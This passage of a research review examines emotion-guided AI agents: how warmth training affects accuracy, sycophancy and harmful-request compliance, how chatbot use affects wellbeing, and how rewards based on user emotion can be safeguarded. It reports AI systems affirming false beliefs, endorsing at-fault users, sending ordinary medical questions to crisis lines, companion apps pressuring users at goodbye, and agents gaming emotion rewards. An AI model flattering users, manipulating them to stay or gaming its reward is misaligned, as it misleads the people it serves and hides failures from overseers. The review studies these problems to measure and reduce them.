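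The researchers also added a sentence to each question, such as "I'm feeling down about everything lately", or a false belief, or both.

| What the message contained | Extra errors by warm models, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| The question alone | 7.43 |
| An emotion (sadness, anger or happiness) | 8.87 |
| Sadness | 11.9 |
| Admiration or deference towards the model | 5.24 |
| A false belief | 11 |
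| A false belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

Neither anger nor happiness made a significant difference on its own, so most of the effect of emotion came from sadness. Sadness increased the accuracy lost to warmth by about 4.5 points, from 7.43 to 11.9. This is a problem for emotion-guided agents, because a developer would probably want the agent to be warmest when the user is sad. The warm models were also about 40% more likely than the originals to affirm a false belief.

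The paper's summary reports a rise in errors of 10 to 30 points, well above the 7.43-point average for plain questions. The larger figures presumably come from particular models and from questions with added feelings or beliefs.

Ibrahim and colleagues checked several other explanations for the warm models' higher error rates. The warm models did about as well as the originals on tests of mathematics and general knowledge, except that the smallest model lost 8.6 points on general knowledge. Warm replies were shorter, but adjusting for length only reduced the average increase in error rate from 7.43 to 6.99 points. In the most important check, they retrained three of the models on the same conversations with the replies rewritten in a cold style (direct, concise and emotionally neutral). Changes in the cold models' error rates ranged from a 3-point rise to a 13-point fall.

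These questions all have correct answers, but the email sender is asking for a judgement. The researchers did find early evidence that warm models also affirm users too readily when giving personal advice.

### Retraining without a change of tone

Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* that the retraining itself may have caused much of the decline in accuracy. A model trained on long, varied chats can get worse at short factual questions, whatever the tone of the replies. To separate the effect of retraining from the effect of tone, they trained some models on the original, unrewritten replies.

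They took 15,870 conversations from the same source and trained three models of about eight billion parameters on three versions of them. One version kept the original replies, and another made every reply warm. The third used *adaptive tone*: direct for factual questions, firm about users' mistakes, professional for medical and other high-stakes topics, and warm for emotional ones. The table shows the change from each model's original score, in percentage points.

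| Test and model | Original replies | Warm replies | Adaptive tone |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics, Llama | −14 | +2 | −9 |
| School mathematics, Qwen | +1 | −3 | +8 |
| School mathematics, DeepSeek | −27 | −23 | −17 |
| Honesty, Llama | −16 | −8 | +20 |
| Honesty, Qwen | +32 | +34 | +37 |
| Honesty, DeepSeek | −26 | −11 | +4 |
| Trivia, Llama | −2 | −6 | −7 |
| Trivia, Qwen | −5 | −9 | −5 |
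| Trivia, DeepSeek | −14 | −5 | −12 |

Llama lost 14 points on school mathematics after training on the original replies, with no change of tone, so warmth can't have caused that loss. On the four tests most like those in the *Nature* study (honesty, trivia, misconceptions and medicine), the warm versions scored on average about 2 points higher than the versions trained on the original replies. In this experiment, warmth didn't lower average accuracy beyond the effect of the training data, although it lowered two models' trivia scores by a further 4 points.

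It is less clear that the same explanation works for the *Nature* study. Its warm models kept their mathematics scores, so the retraining seems to have been much gentler. Shi and colleagues used nearly ten times as many conversations. They also set the learning rate, which controls the size of each adjustment in training, twice as high as it was for the *Nature* study's open models.

### What the cold models can settle

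The cold models are also evidence against the objection. If the conversations had caused the loss of accuracy, models trained on cold versions of them should have become less accurate too, and mostly they didn't. The 2025 preprint of *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, by Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, included cold versions of two models. Shi and colleagues were responding to that preprint and trained no cold models of their own. The published paper added a cold version of a third model, GPT-4o.

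But the cold style may itself raise accuracy on short factual questions, because it is direct and brief. As an invented example, suppose that training on the conversations lowers every model's accuracy by 4 points and the cold style raises it by 4. The cold models would then look unharmed, and only 3 of the 7 points the warm models lost would be due to warmth. Ibrahim and colleagues acknowledge that their two styles may differ in more than warmth. Since the warm and cold models trained on the same conversations, the gap between them must come from the rewriting. But we can't tell from the gap how much is harm from warmth and how much is benefit from coldness, so the University of Oxford's summary, "Warmth itself is the cause", overstates the result. Training on the original replies with the *Nature* study's settings would help to separate the two effects, but neither team did it.

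When Ibrahim and colleagues told models to be warm without retraining them, the loss of accuracy was smaller and less consistent than after retraining, but it still reached 14 points for one model when users stated a false belief. Shi and colleagues also found large losses when they compared an instruction to be warm throughout with one asking for concise, unemotional answers. With the warm instruction, GPT-4o-mini's score fell from 73% to 62% on trivia and from 92% to 85% on school mathematics. Some of the trivia loss may come from strict marking, which can penalise a correct answer for unexpected wording. Llama's score fell from 43% to 22% on medical reasoning but rose from 39% to 65% on mathematics, perhaps because the longer instructions helped it organise its work.

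So warmth can reduce accuracy without retraining, but the effect varies so much between models and tasks that a single figure would be misleading.

### Warmth only where it suits

Shi and colleagues also built a smaller training set of 4,803 examples that matched the tasks in their tests. They trained each model on a uniformly warm version and on an adaptive version in which about a sixth of the replies were warm. The drop in mathematics scores almost disappeared, with no model losing more than 4 points under either version. Uniform warmth also lowered scores on trivia, misconceptions and medical knowledge by at most 3 points. These results support the claim that badly matched data caused much of the earlier damage.

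The honesty scores are harder to reconcile with the paper's title.

| Model | Change in honesty, uniform warmth | Change in honesty, adaptive tone |
|---|---|---|
| Llama | −23 points | −8 points |
| Qwen | −9 points | +20 points |
| DeepSeek | −13 points | −6 points |

The honesty test checks whether a model contradicts its own beliefs under pressure, for instance when a user demands a persuasive article proving that the Moon landing was a hoax. It has only 125 questions, so Qwen's 9-point fall amounts to about 11 questions and could be chance, though a fall in all three models is harder to dismiss as chance. However, the team didn't train the models on a version of the matched data without the change of tone, so they can't separate the effect of warmth from the effect of retraining. They had found the same gap in the earlier research.

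The comparison between uniform and adaptive tone avoids this problem because both versions used the same user messages. Adaptive tone scored 15, 29 and 7 points higher on honesty. Part of this benefit may come from content rather than tone, since the "firm" examples dealt with users' mistakes and so gave the models practice in disagreeing.

Adaptive tone also has drawbacks. Llama's score for writing code fell by 11 points, and uniform warmth produced more empathetic replies in nearly every comparison. Adaptive tone didn't eliminate sycophancy either. On questions of opinion, Llama chose the answer matching the user's stated view 96% of the time before training and 90% afterwards.

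The team then added emotional sentences to the test questions, as Ibrahim and colleagues had done. Sad messages widened the honesty gap between the original Llama and its uniformly warm version from 7 points to 14, but the gap for DeepSeek stayed at 10, so the harm from sadness in the *Nature* study reappeared in only one of the two models. The original Llama's score on medical reasoning also fell from 43% to 29% when questions contained emotion, and it sometimes directed people to crisis support instead of answering. A sad message can therefore reduce accuracy even without warmth training, if the model mistakes an ordinary question for an emergency.

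In a single preliminary run, Shi and colleagues also used reinforcement learning to reward an agent for empathy, as scored by another language model. The agent's empathy rating rose from 3.59 to 3.92 out of 5, its mathematics score didn't change, and its trivia and honesty scores each fell by about 6 points.

### Warmth and harmful requests

A warm model might also be less likely to refuse requests. The *Nature* study found no such effect, but Cheung and Yang (2026) found mixed results when they retrained four small models using the same kind of warm rewriting in *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning*. They also tried a second training set, in which users were blunt and sceptical but the replies stayed warm and calm.

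| Model | Harmful requests met, original | After ordinary warmth training | After training with blunt users |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 | 38% | 52% | 42% |
| Qwen2.5 | 40% | 49% | 41% |
| Mistral | 61% | 36% | 27% |
| Llama | 96% | 56% | 28% |

Ordinary warmth training weakened resistance in two models and strengthened it in the other two. Cheung and Yang used a learning rate twenty times that used for the *Nature* study's open models, which may explain why they saw larger changes. They also had no version trained on the original messages and replies, so some of the effect could come from retraining alone.

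Training with blunt users gave better results than ordinary warmth training in all four models. After correction for the number of comparisons, only Llama's improvement was statistically significant, and Llama had refused almost nothing to begin with. On a second safety test, blunt-user training did better in three of the four models. Both tests identified refusals by typical phrases, so a polite apology followed by harmful help could count as a refusal.

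Cheung and Yang argue that models learn warmth and compliance together because the two usually occur together in friendly conversations. A calm reply to a difficult user is an example of staying warm under pressure. When they made the users blunt but left the replies unchanged, the models complied less often, but two of them became less warm. Both the users' messages and the replies therefore seem to affect how the models behave.

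### Changing the manner but not the facts

The evidence supports a rule that an agent can let emotion change the manner and order of its reply, but not the factual content. The email sender would get a gentler reply, perhaps with the apology draft left until later, but would still hear that the email was unfair. Developers also need to measure whether the agent follows the rule, because the warm models in the *Nature* study were trained on replies meant to contain the same facts.

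*FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, September 2026) is a benchmark that measures both halves of the rule. A simulated user pressured eight recent models over five messages, and the benchmark scored sycophancy separately from mishandling of the user's feelings or choices. Without special instructions, the models were sycophantic in 26% to 64% of the conversations designed to test for it. Seven of the eight mishandled the user's feelings or choices in at most 5.5% of the conversations that tested for that.

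An instruction to put accuracy first cut Gemini 3.8 Flash's sycophancy from 64% to 7%, but raised its failures with feelings and choices from 5.5% to 42%. Judged on sycophancy alone, the instruction would have looked like a clear success. A third instruction, to be both accurate and proportionately warm, reduced Gemini's sycophancy to 25%, and each of the four models that received it failed to respond properly to the user in at most 2 of 110 conversations. These results show that current models can become more honest without becoming cold, although the instruction may work less well elsewhere because Pulipaka and colleagues tuned it against their own scoring rules.

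A developer could test the email chatbot by giving it calm and distraught versions of the same story. A judge who sees only the replies would list what each one tells the sender about the email, the colleague and the need to apologise, and the two lists should match. The test should run for several messages, because 94% of the sycophancy failures in *FIGS* came after the first reply. It should also check the order of each reply, because even a correct verdict can be hard to find. Pulipaka and colleagues count a reply as a failure if it opens with praise for a draft and buries a serious objection among minor edits.

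## Whether people end up better off

A warm and honest reply helps the email sender only if it leads to a result such as an apology or an easier week at work. Hardly anyone has tested emotion-guided agents for long enough to see such results. But researchers have compared chatbots that differ in voice, manner or topic, and several teams measured how people felt when the chat ended and how they were doing weeks later.

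### Four weeks with ChatGPT

OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab published two joint studies in March 2025. One of them, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025), examined ordinary use by having software search more than 3 million conversations for emotional cues, such as affection towards the chatbot or requests for support. Most users rarely showed any. Even among about 6,000 heavy users of ChatGPT's voice mode, most showed a typical cue in fewer than 1% of their conversations, while a few showed it in more than half. Because those users are so few, an average over all users would reveal almost nothing about what happened to them.

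The other study, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), was a randomised trial. The researchers asked adults to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days, and 981 finished. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or no set topic. Questionnaires measured loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

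By the end of the trial, participants were on average less lonely, but they also socialised less. Every group used ChatGPT, so the trial can't show whether ChatGPT caused either change. The researchers recruited 2,539 people, but not all of them finished, and those who did may be unusual.

Participants who used ChatGPT the most ended up lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable than the rest. But participants chose how long to talk, so heavy use may not have caused these differences. Someone whose partner has just moved out, for example, might talk to a chatbot for an hour a day and grow lonelier because of the separation.

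Among people with equal amounts of use, those with a voice mode were less lonely and less dependent than those with text. Adjusting for use can mislead, because a voice may affect how long people talk. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an engaging voice lowers loneliness by 0.10 points at any given level of use, but also leads people to talk for ten more minutes a day, which raises loneliness by 0.15. Overall, the voice makes people lonelier by 0.05, yet the comparison at equal use shows a benefit of 0.10. In the trial, the engaging voice with no set topic was the most common set-up among the heaviest tenth of users. Still, OpenAI's *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) reports that the engaging voice led to no worse outcomes than the neutral voice or text, so any hidden harm from longer use was probably small.

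At equal amounts of use, people who discussed personal topics were lonelier than people with no set topic, but less dependent on the chatbot.

### Wanting the chatbot more and liking it less

A trial from the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, controlled the chatbot's manner more precisely. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) trained a vector in a language model's activations that made the model seek a relationship with the user. The model then joked, claimed to have emotions and experiences of its own, and showed personal interest in the user. The team added or subtracted the vector at different strengths to make five versions, from cold and formal to extremely friendly.

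The researchers randomly assigned each of 2,028 UK adults to one version and one topic, either emotional matters or British politics. Participants discussed the topic with that version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The table compares the relationship-seeking versions with the relationship-avoiding ones. Points are on scales from 0 to 100, and SD stands for standard deviation.

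| Outcome | Difference |
|---|---|
| Pleasantness of mood after a conversation | +2.5 points |
| How engaging the chatbot was | +7.4 points |
| How helpful the chatbot was | +0.2 points (not significant) |
| Sadness when conversations ended | +6.0 points |
| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 points |
| Emotional health after the month (depression, anxiety, wellbeing) | 0.00 SD |
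| Social health after the month (loneliness, connectedness) | +0.04 SD (not significant) |

Relationship-seeking versions were 11 points more engaging in the first session but only 4 points more engaging by the twentieth, and their effect on mood also shrank. But sadness at parting grew over the month, and it grew fastest with the relationship-seeking versions. Kirk and colleagues call this a split between "liking" and "wanting", which psychologists also study in addiction. Wanting rose while liking fell in 23% of participants. The team estimates that one more person would show this pattern for every 23 who used a relationship-seeking version instead of a relationship-avoiding one. A company that judged its chatbot by how often people came back would count this pattern as a success. The pattern is a trend in ratings over four weeks, not a diagnosis.

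The estimated effect on emotional health was zero, with a margin of error of only −0.05 to 0.05 SD. An improvement of 0.05 SD would move someone from the middle of the group to about the 52nd percentile, so a friendlier manner probably didn't improve average emotional health meaningfully. This result compares friendly chatbots with cold ones and doesn't show how either compares with no chatbot. For a rough answer, the team used another 1,506 people who had one conversation and came back a month later. People who talked about their emotions every weekday ended the month no better off than this group, while people who talked about politics did slightly better. The researchers didn't assign people at random between the two studies, so other differences could explain this.

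People became most attached to the moderately friendly version, which used half the vector's full strength, and the friendliest version put some people off. Kirk and colleagues also tested 100 models that companies released between 2023 and 2025. The typical 2025 model behaved like their own model at 0.28 of full strength, and models were becoming more relationship-seeking each year.

At the end of the month, participants could spend extra time saying goodbye to the chatbot, and 44% did. Some commercial apps exploit this reluctance to leave. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas et al., 2025) found that when users said goodbye to popular companion apps, more than a third of the replies applied emotional pressure, such as guilt or a hint that the user was about to miss something. In experiments, these replies produced up to 14 times as much engagement after the goodbye as an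 ordinary farewell did. People stayed because they were curious or annoyed, not because they were enjoying themselves.

### Advice that people follow

*People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports a second trial from the AI Security Institute, in which 2,302 UK adults talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a control group discussed hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had discussed a problem reported following the chatbot's advice, compared with 59.5% of the control group. Even among people with the most severe problems, 62% said they had followed it.

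The team combined ten questionnaires into one wellbeing score. Right after the conversation, people who had discussed a problem scored 0.09 lower than people who had discussed hobbies. By the follow-up the gap was 0.02, which is indistinguishable from zero. The advice had changed what people did, but it had not made them measurably better off than the people who talked about hobbies.

The early dip matters for anyone who trains an agent on the user's mood at the end of a chat. Talking about a problem is less pleasant than talking about a hobby, so the agent could earn a high reward by changing the subject. The email sender would leave in a better mood after ten minutes of talking about their tomato plants, but they still wouldn't have apologized to their colleague.

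Half of the chatbots that discussed problems could see the person's questionnaire answers and personal details. This is probably the closest any of these trials came to comparing an agent that has information about its user's feelings with one that doesn't. People with the better-informed chatbot followed its advice slightly more often (77.7% against 73.6%) and scored 0.05 higher on wellbeing at the follow-up, but they were still no better off than the control group. The benefit over the other chatbots was real but small, and it could have come from the chatbot knowing someone's age or job rather than their mood.

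People who followed the advice felt better than people who ignored it, but the same was true of advice about hobbies. The difference may therefore arise because people who act on suggestions are more motivated or already recovering. The trial also covered only one conversation, and a filter removed potentially harmful advice before anyone saw it.

### Therapy apps and company for the lonely

Chatbots designed for therapy have better results. *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (Heinz et al., 2025) tested Therabot on 210 adults with depression, anxiety or a high risk of eating disorders. Half used it and half went on a waiting list. Quan and colleagues describe the schedule as four weeks of daily use, then four weeks of use whenever people wanted. After eight weeks, depression scores had fallen by about 8 points on a 27-point scale among Therabot's users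 and by about 4 points among those on the waiting list.

A difference of 4 points is large for a treatment of this kind. But people on the waiting list improved about half as much as users did, so the users' before-and-after change greatly overstates the chatbot's effect. A waiting list also provides no attention and little hope of feeling better soon, so the trial can't separate the effect of Therabot's therapeutic technique from the benefit of having something to talk to every day.

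Quan and colleagues also summarise two meta-analyses. One covered 32 randomised trials and found that chatbots reduced symptoms of depression and anxiety in the short term, but found no significant long-term effect. The benefits may have faded, or there may have been too little data to detect them, since most of the trials had no follow-up beyond eight weeks. The other found fewer symptoms but no significant improvement in general psychological wellbeing.

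The larger meta-analysis also found bigger effects for chatbots that responded with empathy and adapted to the person, which is some of the best evidence for emotion-guided agents. But this compares different trials, and a team that builds a more empathetic chatbot may also build a better one in other ways.

Some apps, such as *Flourish*, aim to improve wellbeing in people who aren't ill. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) describes a six-week randomised trial of *Flourish* at several US universities. Students given the app came to feel a stronger sense of belonging and closer to their university, while the control group stayed roughly the same. Students used the app on about 3.5 days a week, although the trial required only two. The result is encouraging because belonging concerns people's lives outside the app, but it relies on the students' own ratings.

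Short conversations with a chatbot also improve mood more than reflection alone does. In *Increasing happiness through conversations with artificial intelligence* (2025), people who had three five-minute conversations with a chatbot about emotional topics were happier straight afterwards than people who wrote a journal about the same topics. PAIR's two-week experiment lacked this kind of comparison, but the 2025 study measured only momentary happiness.

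Companion apps may help most with loneliness. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) reviews experiments in which talking to a companion app reduced loneliness more than watching YouTube, keeping a journal or using a task-focused assistant. The relief was comparable to that from talking to a human stranger, and it came largely from feeling heard. A week-long experiment found similar relief.

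A person can help more than a chatbot when the contact continues. Ruo-Ning Li and colleagues ran a preregistered experiment in which people texted every day with either a supportive chatbot or a randomly chosen human peer. Texting with the peer reduced loneliness more, as beSpacific reported in *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*. The comparison wasn't quite even because people had briefly met their human partner face to face and the chatbot may not have remembered earlier conversations, as the 2026 review points out.

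*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) compared a companion chatbot with word games over 21 days in 183 participants. It found no significant overall effect on social health. With so few participants, the study could easily have missed a benefit or harm of the size seen in the larger trials.

### The colleague's side of the story

None of these measures includes the colleague who received the email. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) came closer by asking people whether they would repair a conflict. In one experiment, 804 people imagined being someone whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong in a dispute, then read a reply that either supported or criticised them. In another, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot over eight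 rounds.

| After an agreeable chatbot, compared with a less agreeable one | Imagined conflict | Real conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | 62% higher | 25% higher |
| Willingness to repair the conflict | 28% lower | 10% lower |
| Rating of the replies' quality | 9% higher | 9% higher |

People gave higher ratings to the replies that made them less willing to apologise. The agreeable chatbot also mentioned the other person less often, which may partly explain why they were less willing. Cheng and colleagues asked people what they intended to do but didn't check whether anyone apologised.

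The imagined conflicts also don't show which reply changed people's minds. The comparison reply told people they were in the wrong, as the Reddit verdict had. Perhaps flattery made people less willing to apologise, or criticism made them more willing, or both. This hardly matters for choosing between the two replies to the email sender, but it does matter for judging whether an agreeable chatbot is worse than no chatbot.

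A later project compared an agreeable chatbot with a neutral one that gave several perspectives without taking sides. In one of its experiments, with 1,099 people, a single conversation with the agreeable chatbot didn't make people blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less. This suggests that some of the effect in Cheng and colleagues' experiments came from the criticism. But both results can be right, because blaming someone less is different from apologising to them.

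*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), from the same project, also reports a three-week study of 1,364 US adults. Three groups discussed personal matters every other day, each with a different chatbot (agreeable, neutral or challenging), and a fourth group had no chatbot. Users of the agreeable chatbot felt better after their conversations than users of the other two, but they ended up less satisfied with their real social lives than users of the neutral one (5.51 against 5.70 on a 7-point scale).

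Users of the agreeable chatbot didn't spend less time with other people, but the chatbot seems to have changed what they compared those people with. Users of the neutral chatbot felt 0.56 points better understood by the people in their lives than by the chatbot, while for users of the agreeable chatbot the gap was only 0.13 points. This gap accounted statistically for 41% of the difference in satisfaction. After three weeks of hearing that their feelings make perfect sense, someone may find a friend who asks "but what did she do to deserve it?" less understanding.

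The fall in satisfaction was small, and the researchers had registered that measure as exploratory. It is still the clearest experimental case of mood improving in the chat while something outside it got worse. Users may also choose the agreeable chatbot for themselves. When another 500 people tried all three chatbots without labels, 54.6% most wanted to continue with the agreeable one, mainly because they felt it understood them best and was the easiest to talk to.

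### After a year

Nobody has assigned people to use an AI companion for a year, so longer studies have observed what people chose to do themselves. In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, an app for talking to invented characters, and reached 439 of them again about 12 months later. Those who still used chatbots intensively, either for company or to confide in them, had slightly lower wellbeing than others, even after adjusting for their initial wellbeing. They also spent less time with people in person.

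The researchers conclude that lost time with people mainly explains the lower wellbeing, but their results support a weaker claim. For intensity of use, the link through time with people was about −0.02, meaning that someone whose use was one standard deviation above average would have wellbeing 0.02 standard deviations lower by that route. The link that remained after accounting for time with people was larger, at −0.06, though not statistically significant. Time with people therefore accounts for only about a quarter of the total.

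The survey also measured current chatbot use, time with people and wellbeing all at the follow-up, so the correlations don't establish which changed first. People may have seen less of their friends because they were talking to a chatbot, or they may have turned to the chatbot after becoming unhappy and withdrawing from their friends.

Dunigan Folk and Elizabeth Dunn surveyed people four times over a year to study whether loneliness leads to chatbot use or the reverse. There were 2,149 participants, according to PsyPost's *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*. In *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, the answer depended on the measure. When a single question measured emotional isolation, more social use of chatbots predicted more loneliness later. On a broader and more stable measure of social connection,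 feeling less connected predicted more chatbot use later, but chatbot use didn't significantly predict a loss of connection. A single question picks up changes that a stable scale may miss, but it is also noisier. Repeated surveys help show the order of events, but they can't rule out a third cause, such as a move to a new city that makes someone lonely for months.

### Why the measures disagree

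Much of the disagreement comes from what researchers compare a chatbot with. Chatbots appear to help more than a waiting list, a journal or YouTube, but not much more than a different chatbot, a chat about hobbies or a fellow student. Therabot's trial shows that people with depression can do better with a chatbot than with nothing, which is consistent with Luettgau and colleagues' finding that serious advice needn't do more for the average adult than small talk.

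Participants also differ in how much their scores can improve, because a contented person already scores close to the best possible result on a depression questionnaire and someone with severe depression does not. A chatbot that helped only people with severe depression would look very effective in a clinical trial of depressed patients but show little or no benefit in a sample of the general public.

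Surveys of existing users have the opposite bias, because people who are already worse off may turn to chatbots more. Suppose that lonely people average 8 on a loneliness scale and everyone else averages 4, that only the lonely people use a companion app, and that the app lowers their score by 1. A survey would find users at 7 and everyone else at 4, so the app would appear to make people lonely even though it had helped every user. Measuring people's loneliness at the start reduces this problem, but not if they began using the app because their loneliness was already getting worse.

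The timing of a measurement also affects what it can detect. A rating at the end of a chat measures whether the chat was pleasant, and a four-week trial can miss a slow change. If someone's time with friends fell by 1% each week, it would be down about 4% after four weeks, which few trials would detect, and about 40% after a year.

### A trial that could settle it

None of these trials tests the effect of the emotion estimate alone. Kirk and colleagues varied how friendly the chatbot was, and Luettgau and colleagues gave the chatbot a mix of personal information. A direct test would compare the same agent with and without an estimate of how its users feel, and follow those users for at least six months.

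The difficulty is that a language model picks up emotion from the user's words whether or not it receives a separate estimate. One way round this is to have another model rewrite each message in flat language before the agent sees it. "I feel sick about this email I sent" would become "The user sent an email and wants to discuss it", and the researchers would then control what the agent knows about the sender's feelings. They could assign people at random to four groups:

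| Group | What the agent receives | What the group helps to test |
|---|---|---|
| Real estimate | The flat message and an estimate of this user's emotion | Whether guiding by emotion helps |
| No estimate | The flat message only | What the agent achieves without it |
| Borrowed estimate | The flat message and another user's estimate | Whether any emotional reply would do as well |
| No agent | Nothing, since these people carry on as usual | Whether having an agent helps at all |

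The borrowed estimate serves as a placebo. If the group with borrowed estimates did as well as the group with real ones, the benefit would come from the agent sounding concerned, and accurate detection would add nothing. But rewriting the messages would make the agent slightly worse at understanding users, so the trial might overstate how much an estimate helps an ordinary chatbot. The researchers could measure this effect by adding a group whose agent sees the original messages.

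Mood after each chat should be one of the outcomes, mainly to see whether it predicts the others. The other outcomes should include symptoms, life satisfaction, time with other people and whether users did what they had decided to do. A friend or colleague of each user could also report how their relationship was going, without knowing which group the user was in. This would include the views of people like the one who received the email. A final measurement a month after the agent is withdrawn would show whether people could manage without it.

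Such a trial needs to be large, because the effects so far have been small. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of $d$ standard deviations between two groups at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

$$n = \frac{2\,(1.96 + 0.84)^2}{d^2}$$

people. For $d = 0.1$ this is 1,568. If wellbeing at the start correlates at 0.7 with wellbeing at the end, adjusting for it removes about half of the variation, and 800 people per group would do. If a third of them drop out, the researchers should recruit 1,200 per group, or 4,800 for the four groups. They should also try to follow up everyone they assigned, including people who stopped using the agent, since people may stop because it isn't helping.

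This design tests an agent that uses the estimate as context for its replies. An agent trained to raise the estimate would need a separate group of users, and the researchers would need a rule for stopping early if those users began to do worse. That rule couldn't rely on users' mood ratings, because the agent would have learned to raise them.

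## Setting limits and testing before release

A trial with 4,800 people and six months of follow-up would take most of a year, and developers usually have to decide on a release sooner. A shorter procedure can still catch known failures. It starts before training, when the developer decides what the emotion estimate may influence.

### Decide whether emotion may enter the reward

The estimate can inform an agent's replies without entering its reward, as it does in PAIR. The main argument for keeping it out of the reward is that the developer can still use it to measure how users feel. If training has never pushed the agent to raise the estimate, a rise probably reflects a change in the users. Once the agent has been trained to raise it, a rise could mean happier users or an agent that has learned what the detector overrates. OpenAI's thumbs-up ratings had this problem in April 2025. Keeping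 the estimate out of the reward also limits the effect of its errors, since a wrong reading spoils one reply but doesn't change how the agent treats everyone.

The argument for using emotion as a training reward is that some skills are hard to write down as instructions. RLVER's training cut the share of failed support conversations from 76% to 9%, and few developers could have listed in advance what the model learned about timing. Leaving out an explicit emotion reward also may not keep emotion out of training. People who rate replies tend to prefer the ones that make them feel good, so ordinary preference training probably contains an emotion reward that nobody has measured, whereas developers can at least reduce the strength of an explicit one.

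By default, how an agent uses its estimate of the user's mood should depend on whether anyone can check the outcome. A program can check whether a hotel booking meets the customer's requirements, and LUSTER did best when its reward combined the booking's success with the customer's mood. The email sender's chat has no comparable check, so the estimate should only shape replies and trigger help there.

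A developer who keeps emotion scores out of the reward also has to keep them out of the choice between versions. If different scores would have led the team to release a different model, emotion is part of the objective, even if the training code doesn't include it.

### Choose safeguards for the reward

If emotion is part of the reward, controlling the mix of simulated users is the safeguard with the best evidence, because researchers have changed the mix and observed the effect. Zhang and colleagues want developers to audit and report the mix as they would a reward function. They also note that their result depends on a simulator that gives higher scores to the replies validation-seekers prefer. Other simulators may not do this to the same degree, so developers should test their own.

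This takes an afternoon rather than a training run. The developer collects a few hundred stories in which the user was at fault and writes two equally warm replies to each, one clearing the user and one naming the fault. The simulator scores both, and the average difference is the reward gap that pushes an agent towards endorsement. In the invented figures used earlier, validation-seekers gave 0.6 more for an endorsement and made up 24.6% of users, so the gap was about 0.15. If the developer adds users who give 0.4 more for a challenge, the share $s$ that closes the gap satisfies

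$$0.4\,s = 0.6 \times 0.246$$

which makes $s$ about 37%. Zhang and colleagues suggest adding such users but haven't tried it. It might not be enough, because their models rarely challenged anyone during training.

Honesty can also act as a constraint. Keerthana and Gupta proposed maximising reward while keeping an average cost under a ceiling, and the cost could count every reply that clears someone who was at fault. In simulation the developer writes the stories and so knows who was at fault. A single ceiling is too easy to satisfy, though, because an agent could simply stop reassuring people. Two limits work better. For the model that Zhang and colleagues started from, they would be

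$$F \le 0.34 \qquad H \ge 0.61$$

where $F$ is the share of at-fault users that the agent endorses and $H$ the share of blameless ones. Lowering the bar raises both rates and breaks the first limit, while raising the bar breaks the second. The agent can only meet both by staying where it is or by getting better at telling the two groups apart.

The evidence for constraints and penalties of this kind is weak. Keerthana and Gupta have no results, and they acknowledge that they can't guarantee a trained agent would respect the ceiling. The closest experiments tested Zhang and colleagues' penalties, which had erratic effects. One penalty, for endorsing users who wanted to reflect on what had happened, lowered endorsement in one run and raised it in another. In the third run, endorsement fell in situations like those in training, but in unfamiliar situations it was 9.5 points higher among at-fault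 people who asked for honesty.

They didn't test the exact correction that Shapira and colleagues derived, which may do better. That correction needs a reliable detector of agreement throughout training. Shapira and colleagues cite earlier work in which subtracting an agreement score reduced sycophancy, but that system only picked the best of several replies, and nobody trained a model against the detector.

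A developer could also compare emotion scores only between replies that reach the same verdict. Suppose two replies to the email sender endorse them and score 0.9 and 0.7, while two name the fault and score 0.5 and 0.3. Measured against the overall average of 0.6, both endorsements gain and both honest replies lose. Measured against the average for their own verdict, the better reply of each kind gains 0.1 and the worse one loses 0.1. The probability of a reply splits into two parts:

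$$\log \pi(\text{reply}) = \log \pi(\text{verdict}) + \log \pi(\text{wording} \mid \text{verdict})$$

Within each verdict the gains and losses add up to zero, so their effects on the first part cancel and training acts on the wording. The agent would learn to break bad news gently without learning to break it less often. So far, only the arithmetic supports this. A real agent might describe a fault so softly that the sender misses it but the judge still counts it as named.

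Delayed outcomes seem like the most natural safeguard but have the least evidence behind them. None of the training methods described earlier rewards anything that happens after the conversation, and noise is one likely reason. Suppose two replies differ by 1 point in their effect on valence at the end of a chat but by only 0.2 points a week later, after sleep, work and the weather have also affected it. If valence has a standard deviation of about 2 points across people, the developer needs 63 people per reply to detect the first difference and 1,568 to detect the second. If one person in five answers the follow-up message, the developer needs 7,840 conversations per reply to detect the second difference. Large companies have that many conversations, but the people who answer may differ from those who don't. Delayed outcomes are probably more useful for testing a finished agent than for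 training one.

Jiao, Murali and Afroogh (2026), in *AI Empathy Erodes Cognitive Autonomy in Younger Users*, propose a penalty on mirroring the user's emotion. They worry that teenagers who always receive validation won't learn to manage anxiety themselves. Their reward is

$$R_{\text{stoic}}(x,y) = R_{\text{helpful}}(x,y) - \lambda_S \max\bigl(0,\ \text{sim}(E(x),E(y)) - \tau\bigr)$$

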